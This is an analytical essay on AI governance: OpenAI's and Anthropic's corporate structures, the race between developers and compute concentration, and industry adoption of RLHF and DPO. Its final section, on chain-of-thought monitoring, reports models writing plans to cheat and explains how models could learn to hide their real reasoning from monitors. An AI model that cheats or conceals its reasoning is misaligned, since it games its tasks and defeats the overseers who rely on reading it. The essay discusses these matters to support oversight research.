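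The employees had a financial reason to revolt, because a pending share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion would have let them sell some of their equity. Many were also loyal to Altman, and the board never explained in any detail what he had done. The crisis shows that staff can defeat a board, but it is unclear how much of their motive was financial.

It is also unclear whether safety was the cause. In the Harvard law paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) conclude that the directors apparently acted at least partly because they thought the safety mission demanded it. According to OpenAI's summary of an independent review, the decision arose from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published that summary after Altman had returned, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

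Part of the board's problem was that it took such a drastic step. Dismissing a chief executive puts the whole company at risk, so everyone with a stake in it has a reason to resist. The staff would have had much less to lose from an order to hold back one model for two months, and they might have accepted it.

### The conversion of 2025

Investors then pressed for a more normal structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI first planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after public opposition and talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

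In October 2025 the subsidiary became a *public benefit corporation*, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' returns. By OpenAI's account, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints every director, and Gioino reports that its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. Under the terms agreed with the attorneys general, directors deciding a safety or security question may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

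OpenAI has sold more shares since then. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* puts the company's value at $852 billion after it raised $122 billion from outside investors. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its 26% stake would have shrunk to about 22%. The Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake.

The conversion also ended the profit cap, and who gains from that depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let *V* be the total OpenAI ever pays its owners, and *C* the most that the capped investors could have taken. Under the old rules, the non-profit would have received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was below *C*. With a 26% stake, it receives 0.26*V*. The old rules are better for the non-profit only if *V* − *C* is greater than 0.26*V*, that is, if *V* is more than about 1.35 times *C*.

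If the caps added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure, the non-profit would do better under the new rules as long as OpenAI paid out less than $1.35 trillion, and worse if it paid out more. The cap existed for the second case, in which general AI makes one company extremely rich. However, the Foundation has a right to extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up part of the difference.

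Fried told Gioino that the new directors are not really more constrained than those of 2023. He said that Altman selected the current board, and that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the board of the company it is supposed to supervise. Fried expects no drama from these directors, but he thinks a structure has to work for decades and for whoever comes next. If the arrangement made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen it.

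So far, though, the attorneys general have been the most effective enforcers in this history. They had the power to block a conversion that investors wanted, and the non-profit kept control. They could resist pressure far more easily than the board could in 2023, because neither official's position depended on OpenAI's staff or investors.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued as a donor in 2024 to enforce its original purpose. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of "stealing a charity". He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

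On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury in California unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. To be within these limits, the harm to him had to have occurred after a cutoff date, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk argued that he had understood the full extent of the change at OpenAI only in 2023, but the jury rejected this after deliberating for less than two hours.

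As a result, nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI has also taken a separate trade secrets case against OpenAI to that court.

Musk was poorly placed to defend the charity. He owned a rival AI company, and International Business Times Australia notes that in early 2018 he had offered to take charge of OpenAI, either by owning most of a new for-profit arm or by making it part of his car company, Tesla. But the ruling would be a problem for a better claimant too. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps over several years, so there is little harm to sue over at the first step, and the deadline for suing may have passed by the time the direction is obvious.

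### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company in 2021. They were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Founding Anthropic also added a competitor to the race, and WGCU describes the two companies as closely matched since Anthropic launched its Claude models in 2023. In most versions of the Oxford model, an extra team makes the race more dangerous. Founding a safer company helps only if its better conduct, or its influence on the others, outweighs the added danger.

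Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation gave its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who compared the company's filings, found that later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit. Both wordings are so broad that it would be hard to prove in court that a particular product violated them.

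In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to act through the directors it elects.

Critics doubted early on that the trust could do anything investors disliked. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, under terms that Anthropic had not published. Fried and Reiter call the same provision, which let a supermajority of stockholders remove the trust, a "kill switch". They think it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will push for safety but back off before they do serious damage to the business.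 However, these trustees will also back off when safety requires such damage.

The trust was slow to use even its basic power to appoint directors. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, compiled the record in a forum comment. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down in May. By Kingston's count, that left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The trustees were then a global health executive, a national security expert and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Kingston thought they represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but were weaker on the danger of losing control of an AI. Trustees who cannot judge whether a model is safe have to rely on the managers they are supposed to check.

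### What the public bought in November 2026

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Investors paid $81.3 billion for 980 million shares at $83 each, at a company valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). They got about 5% of the company. The prospectus, published on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control.

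| Class | Who holds it | Vote on general matters | Financial stake | Special power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% in total | Yes | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders | 50.1% | No | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | No | Votes on a few special matters |
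| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None | Yes | None |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven founders each have one vote on how to use the single Class F share, and a majority decides. Four people can therefore outvote every other shareholder on general matters. The founders own about 9% of the company between them, but their 50.1% of the votes stays the same however many shares Anthropic issues. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the prospectus's warning that this could make an unwanted merger or a vote to remove directors more difficult.

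The trust appoints four of the board's seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Public shareholders can vote on those three seats but cannot outvote the founders if the founders vote together.

The rule for dissolving the trust also changed. Before the listing, by Fried and Reiter's account, a supermajority of stockholders could dissolve it. NPR reports that this now takes the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder can stop outside investors from removing the trust. This weakens Fried's argument that fear of investors would keep the trustees moderate, because the trustees now have to fear mainly the founders.

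That creates a different weakness. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee". The blogger thezvi likewise concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Such an alliance is most likely when the trust disagrees with management, which is also when the trust is most needed.

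Employees could lose a lot of money if a model is delayed. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity, or almost $44 million each on average. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose more than $4 million. Anthropic has partly allowed for this. Thezvi reports that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Someone who has given shares away has less to gain personally from a high share price. But employees who have pledged shares can still threaten to resign, which is the threat that worked at OpenAI.

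The listing did give small shareholders the power to sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can bring such a suit against the directors of a public benefit corporation. At a private company they need 2% of the shares, which would be worth about $30 billion at Anthropic's listing price, but at a listed company $2 million worth is enough. However, courts will rarely overturn a decision that directors made on good information and without a conflict of interest, and people harmed by an AI model cannot sue on this ground unless they own shares.

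### Whether legal form makes a difference

Directors of an ordinary company can spend money on safety if they can plausibly say that it will eventually pay off. They can lose in court if they openly put another goal ahead of profit. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified advertising site, because the controlling owners had adopted it to protect a community-minded culture and not to increase the company's value. Directors of a public benefit corporation can lawfully give up profit for its mission and say so. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, so buyers of its shares cannot easily claim that it misled them.

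The founders' votes protect that freedom from the stock market, because a hedge fund that wants faster releases cannot buy enough shares to replace the board. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so they have less to gain than their wealth suggests.

These arrangements allow the people in charge to be careful but do not require it. Founders who want to win the race can also use their 50.1% to do so, and shareholders who think them reckless cannot outvote them. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run in 2026 shows that the company will accept some disadvantage, but the delay would have tested the trust only if the trustees had imposed it on unwilling managers. As of June 2026, Fried considered the structure untested.

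Investors do not seem to expect Anthropic's trust to give up large profits. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the shares. But the price was above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the shares rose another 17% on the first day. Buyers may have believed that safety is good for business, or that the trust would never cost them much.

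Suppliers and partners have influence without votes, as Microsoft did in 2023. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, each own roughly a tenth of Anthropic in non-voting shares. Anthropic has also committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon and $111 billion with Google on cloud computing, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures quoted by thezvi. Anthropic would owe much of that money even if it paused for a year and left the computers unused.

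Fried and Reiter also warn that people appointed to protect a mission may do too much instead of too little. They found only one earlier company that let self-appointed guardians override investors in this way. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. It then gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

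Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman kept his job while the directors who had tried to remove him lost theirs, and the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start ventures that could compete with the company. The comparison is fair, because if the board had done nothing, Altman would still have been chief executive, but with more sceptical directors above him. But two companies are too few to show that guardians usually backfire, and they do not show what a board would achieve by using smaller powers earlier.

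Other mission-controlled companies are of little use as models for a frontier AI developer. SAN compares OpenAI's structure to that of Hershey, the chocolate maker, which a charitable trust controls. Fried and Reiter reply that the missions behind Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk fit closely with what investors want, while Patagonia and Bosch have no outside investors. A frontier developer needs enormous sums from outsiders and may one day have to withhold from them the product they paid for. Gioino notes that when Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded their own AI companies, neither gave anyone the power to refuse investors in this way.

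Even a trust that worked perfectly would bind only one company. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into any profitable business that a guarded company gives up for its mission. Anthropic's managers seem to feel the same pressure. By thezvi's reading, the prospectus says that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI models to build their successors.

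## 2012 to 2026: who can afford to build the first general AI

A charter or a trust can influence general AI only if the organisation it binds can afford to build it. In 2012 a university could still afford to build the best model in a major branch of AI. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet on two graphics cards designed for video games. It won that year's main image recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought the researchers' start-up the following year.

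### From universities to companies

Modern AI research needs data, skilled people and computing power, and over the next decade companies pulled ahead in all three. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, an article from the think tank Brookings, measures the change in several ways.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' share of the biggest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
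| New AI PhDs who joined companies | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Benchmarks on which companies, alone or with universities, had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

Companies took over model building much more completely than research. In 2020, 38% of the conference papers had an author from a company, but a year later 96% of the biggest models came from industry. An academic can still publish a new alignment method or other idea, but a company will probably train the model that uses it.

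Cost is the main reason that companies, rather than universities, train the largest AI models. By 2023, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), academic laboratories could no longer pay for the necessary computing alone, and companies carried out almost all of the largest training runs. Brookings reports that companies' image recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones in 2021. Canada's national computing service could meet only a fifth of academic demand for GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. US civilian agencies spent about $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, roughly what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

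In AI, companies do some of the basic research themselves, whereas in many other sciences universities do it and companies turn it into products. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and companies put it into their own models almost at once. A company that can afford the largest experiments therefore has a large influence on which basic questions the field studies.

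Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities built five together, and a university alone built one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 between them. The list is hand-picked and includes many models well behind the frontier, so it probably understates companies' share of the most capable ones.

Smaller organisations can still do well on some tasks. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Stanford HAI credits careful selection of training data. But general AI would have to do well on nearly every kind of intellectual work, and no university or non-profit has come close to leading across that range.

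### Capital, computing power and revenue

A frontier developer raises money and spends much of it on computing power to train a better model. That model brings in customers, and their payments and investors' expectations of growth help the developer raise more money for a larger model. A developer that can't fund one round of this cycle will struggle to enter the next.

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI chips now provide as much computing power as 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which launched in 2022. That total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a developer that bought no new computing power for a year would lose about 70% of its share. AI data centres can draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state at peak demand.

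Investors paid more than $200 billion in total for the stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon and Google a similar amount for cloud computing over several years.

Revenue is harder for outsiders to check than the other parts of the loop. Privately held developers do not have to publish audited accounts, and the figures that reach the press are often "annualised", which means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this figure can be far above the past year's revenue, and it does not measure profit.

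Even a developer with plenty of money needs suppliers that are willing and able to serve it, and a few large suppliers have considerable influence over which developers can grow. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Each also owns about a tenth of Anthropic, and some of the money they invest in AI developers can return to them as cloud sales.

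Additional computing power has diminishing returns, so the loop does not guarantee that the richest developer pulls further ahead. Capability and computing power roughly follow a power law, in which reducing errors by a given percentage requires the same multiple of computing power each time. If the error rate is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, an exponent chosen for illustration, ten times as much computing power cuts errors by only 11%. The loop continues as long as customers will pay enough for that 11%, or investors believe that they eventually will.

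### Whether a cautious company can stay in the lead

Some people go further and argue that competition leaves only the hasty companies at the frontier. A company that puts safety before speed releases its models later, so it loses customers, then investors, and then the ability to pay for its next model. This selection would happen even if no company ever changed its mind about safety.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that even developers who want to be cautious may feel compelled to rush because they fear that others will overtake them. This pressure changes developers' choices, whereas selection removes the developers who resist it. Their formal model is about two countries, so it offers little direct evidence about which companies survive.

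A simple calculation shows how selection could work. Two companies start with equal computing power and reinvest everything they earn. One spends a tenth of its budget on safety work that brings in no money, so its computing power grows by a factor 10% smaller than its rival's in each round of investment. After five rounds, it has 59% of its rival's computing power. Under the power law above, its model makes only about 3% more errors.

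A 3% difference would hardly matter to customers who also care about price, reliability or trust, but it could ruin the lower-scoring company if every customer and investor wanted only the top-scoring model. The strength of selection therefore depends heavily on how much a company loses by coming second.

Anthropic is a useful test case because it markets itself as safety-focused and has continued to build some of the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In February 2024, about three years after Anthropic was founded, its Claude 3 Opus became the first model to overtake OpenAI's GPT-4 on that index. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its valuation was well above OpenAI's from earlier that year.

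Its emphasis on safety may have helped. Businesses want models that follow instructions and do not leak their data, and some researchers prefer an employer that shares their worries about AI. For that kind of safety, the alignment tax could be zero or negative. But customers have much less reason to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including people who bought from other developers.

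Anthropic also moved quickly. Epoch's data shows that it released Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in the 28 weeks between 24 November 2025 and 9 June 2026. OpenAI released four main versions of GPT-5 in the same period, and both companies released a new model on 5 February 2026. A company that regularly gave up speed for safety would be unlikely to release models at this rate, although release dates do not show how carefully a company tested its models.

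Anthropic seems to have done safety work while keeping pace with its rivals. Its record disproves the crude version of the selection argument, in which any serious attention to safety ruins a company. The more important version, in which a company that falls a year behind for the sake of safety can't raise money for its next model, remains untested because Anthropic has never been in that position. One successful company is also a biased sample, because a cautious company that failed to attract investors early on would have left little trace.

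### Whether anyone will be clearly first

Recent leads in AI have been short, although many arguments about AI races assume that one developer will reach general AI well before the others. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From then until June 2026, seventeen models took the lead, typically for about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

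This count exaggerates how often the lead moves between companies, because a company's new model can overtake its own earlier one. In Epoch's table, OpenAI's models led for nearly all of the year to June 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days in late 2025. But the margins were often tiny. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3, and the uncertainty range for each score spanned more than ten points.

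Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind the leading models. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open model with past leading models to find the most recent date when the leader was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months. The test was lenient, since an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in just 5% of resampled results. When Epoch required a higher score, the lag grew to six months.

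The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests their developers tune them for public tests. Leading companies also sometimes don't release their best models. In Epoch AI's comparison, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months after 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that period came from the United States.

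Legal scholars who favour stronger competition rules have warned that AI could become a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but each answer from it costs little. A company with a popular model also collects more data from users, which it can use to improve the model and attract more users.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) replies that a leading AI model, unlike a railway, becomes nearly obsolete in six months. Training the best model in the world is enormously expensive, it argues, but training an equally good one half a year later is cheap. Under the power law used earlier, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's computing power makes only about 12% more errors. Better training methods also steadily reduce the cost of catching up.

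They also think user data matters less than it did. Developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises hard problems in virtual environments and learns from its correct answers. Engineers can build those environments without millions of users.

Some of the cost figures that Goldstein and Salib cite need caution, such as DeepSeek's claim that it trained its hit model for $294,000. DeepSeek supplied the number, and the cost of a training run leaves out most of what a company spends on staff, failed experiments and equipment. But the general point is consistent with Epoch's measurements, since cheaper models have repeatedly reached the previous frontier within months.

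Developers would also have less reason to race if followers could catch up quickly. Abraham and colleagues give the country that builds general AI first a payoff of *A* and the other country *B*, since it can still adopt the winner's technology. A country that raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points by speeding up gains 0.2 × (*A* − *B*), before counting the added danger. If *A* is 100, the gain is 16 when *B* is 20, but only 4 when *B* is 80.

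However, fast followers also keep the race close. If they halve both the leader's lead and what a team loses when a rival wins, the two effects on safety cancel out in the Oxford model. A competitive market may therefore benefit customers without making the race safer.

The strongest reason to expect a clear winner is that AI models may take over much of AI research. Developers would use each model to help build a more capable successor, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Suppose one company is two months ahead of a rival, and capability, measured on some scale, doubles every year. The leader's AI is then about 12% more capable. If automated research shortens the doubling time to two months for both companies, the same two-month lead makes the leader's AI twice as capable as its rival's.

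Automated research would also strengthen the loop between capital and computing power, because a developer could use its chips both to run more automated researchers and to train larger models. Leaders might then keep their best models for internal use, leaving followers with less to copy. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, so outsiders already have little access to the leaders' methods.

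On the other hand, AI researchers may run short of computing power for their experiments, and followers could automate their own research with models that are only slightly worse. The measurements so far are inconclusive. The average lag of open models rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026, a small change that could have several causes. The evidence is consistent with a close race among a few companies today, but it is only a weak guide to what would happen once AI models did most of the research.

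### Governments and international projects

General AI does not have to come from an ordinary company, and Bostrom (2025) compares several alternatives in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. When he wrote the paper, no international organisation was running a frontier AI project, and no national government was publicly known to be running one.

A rich government could pay to build a general AI, but it would need chips from the same few suppliers as companies and would have to hire researchers whom companies pay very well. People often propose a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Such a project would remove investors' demand for profit but not the race between countries, which can be a prisoner's dilemma in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

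A state project might not answer to the public either. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice president. A government with the first general AI could use it to automate policing, propaganda and intelligence analysis, which would make it harder for voters to regain control.

An international public laboratory, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, would give more countries a say. It could also reduce competition between governments if the main rivals joined. Bostrom doubts that the leading countries would agree to share power, or that such an organisation could move fast enough to compete. Negotiating the treaties alone might take years.

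Existing public plans are much smaller. The proposed US National AI Research Resource would give academics computing power and data at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years, according to Brookings. Investors paid about 31 times as much for Anthropic's shares in a single listing. The programme could help universities inspect companies' models and develop alternatives for the public good, but it could not fund a rival to the leading developers. In 2026, economists modelled how a large, cautious public developer would affect the race.

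Bostrom prefers to keep general AI in companies and let people, pension funds and governments everywhere buy shares in them, including governments that the United States sees as rivals. Under his proposal, the host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Putting data centres in several countries would make that promise harder to break.

Bostrom argues that his proposal would spread the gains more evenly than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population, so if they alone owned a project in equal shares, the Gini coefficient for its ownership worldwide would be about 0.96. Bostrom roughly estimates the coefficient for world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal. The comparison leaves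 out taxes, which he expects to favour his proposal further.

Shared ownership could also make the race safer. A country that owned part of a foreign developer would share in its profits, which would reduce enmity much as a windfall clause does. Foreign ownership would do the most to calm an international race, but it is probably the hardest feature of shared ownership to get. The US government already uses export controls and investment restrictions against its competitors, and it might not let them buy large stakes in the company building general AI.

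A company can have many shareholders and still be controlled by a few people. Anthropic's listing moved it closer to Bostrom's proposal because anyone with a suitable brokerage account could buy its shares, but its founders kept a majority of the votes. Bostrom would allow share classes with different voting rights, though he thinks votes should ideally be spread widely too. He also expects profit to remain an important motive, so his proposal changes who benefits from a company's work more than it changes what the company aims for.

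He also does not decide between one company and several. If there are several, competitors may take whatever business a careful company gives up. Governments could instead help one company gain a large lead, for example by letting it buy its competitors or by restricting their access to chips. A leader with no close rival could take its time, but everyone else would depend on how well its owners and its host government used that freedom.

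## 2017 to 2026: whether companies would use an alignment method found in a university

Companies train nearly all of the largest AI models, so an academic who discovers an alignment method usually needs a company to adopt it. Companies usually hear of new methods because they take part in so much of the field's research. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. It may also cost too much, or be incompatible with a training process that the academic has never seen. Even after adopting a method, a company can stop using it without announcing the change if nobody outside can check.

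### Learning from human feedback

Companies developed the method that made chatbots usable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team mainly from OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs. People watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and chose the one they preferred, and the program was trained on these choices. They had to judge less than 1% of what a program did, and about an hour of their time could teach it a complex new behaviour.

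OpenAI later applied the idea to its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, GPT-3 answered more prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Researchers call the whole procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

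OpenAI named the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For its customers' tasks, OpenAI could therefore improve a model more with RLHF than by making it 100 times as large, and for much less money. This gave companies a commercial reason to use RLHF even if they did not care about safety.

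InstructGPT did less well on the parts of alignment that its users did not ask for. It usually followed harmful instructions. When the researchers prompted the largest models to be biased, InstructGPT's text had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

### What the tax came to

The same experiment measured an alignment tax. RLHF made the model worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues partly fixed this by mixing some of GPT-3's original training, in which it predicts the next word of ordinary text, into the reinforcement learning. The table gives scores for the largest model, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

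| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
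| French to English translation | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

With worked examples, the fix recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of the loss on the other two tests. Without them, it recovered only about 15% of the loss on DROP.

The fix reduced the loss in test scores but also reversed some of RLHF's gain in truthfulness. On a test of truthfulness, GPT-3 gave a true and informative answer 25% of the time, the RLHF model 75%, and the model with the fix 69%. When the prompt also told the models to decline to comment unless they were certain, the figures were 24%, 59% and 32%.

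The tax in computing power was small. The fix doubled the length of the reinforcement learning stage, but that stage still used only 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues considered the small tax good news, because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

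### From Stanford to Meta and Mistral

RLHF was effective but awkward to run. A developer had to train a separate reward model, keep generating new answers during training, and tune a reinforcement learning algorithm that was often unstable. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to avoid all three by using the language model itself as the reward model.

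RLHF trains a model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point, and a number β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. In the best model for this aim, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by *e* to the power *r*/β, where *r* is the answer's reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward. If training has made an answer *a* times as likely as before, its implied reward is β × ln *a*, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. That term cancels in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt.

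The usual model of human choice sets the odds that a person prefers one answer to another at *e* to the power of the difference between the answers' rewards. If training has made the preferred answer *a* times as likely and the rejected one *b* times as likely, these odds are *a*/*b* to the power β. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model to raise the odds of the choices that people made, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

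If β is 0.5, for example, and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other, *a*/*b* is 4 and the odds are 2 to 1. The model implies that about 67% of people would prefer the first answer. If β is 0.1, *a*/*b* must be about 1,000 to give the same odds, so a low β lets the model move much further from where it started.

The Stanford group tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. The tests did not show whether it would work at the scale companies use.

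In December 2023, seven months after the Stanford paper, the French company Mistral had a chat model trained with DPO. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes this model as the best open-weight model of that month. Meta tried both DPO and PPO on Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), DPO needed less computing power than PPO on large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

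Developers still use DPO, though often alongside reinforcement learning. Mistral used a version of it as the last stage of alignment for its reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026). OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, goes through DPO before a final stage of reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through DPO after reinforcement learning. These developers all publish their models' weights. Developers of the leading closed models reveal much less about their training, so outsiders cannot easily tell how widely they use DPO.

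DPO's history shows that companies sometimes use alignment research from universities. But it is weak evidence of what they would give up for safety, because DPO saved Meta money and improved its model. It was also a cheaper way to do a kind of alignment that a company had invented.

### A safeguard that can cost something

Preserving readable reasoning is a harder test, because it may make a developer's models less capable while much of the benefit goes to other people. Reasoning models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A second AI system can read this working and flag signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues urged developers to take care not to lose this means of monitoring. The co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all writing as individuals.

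The safeguard works because a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word, and only the written words can carry results from the later layers back to the earlier ones. A model that needs a long chain of steps therefore has to write some of them down. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. Researchers have caught models writing plans to cheat, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

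Korbak and colleagues identified several ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. If developers greatly expand training that rewards only correct answers, the written reasoning could drift away from ordinary English. If they reward written reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write harmless-looking text while it reasons in some other way. Rewarding only the final answer can have a weaker version of the same effect, because many of the same parameters produce the answer and the written reasoning. New designs could also let a model reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read.

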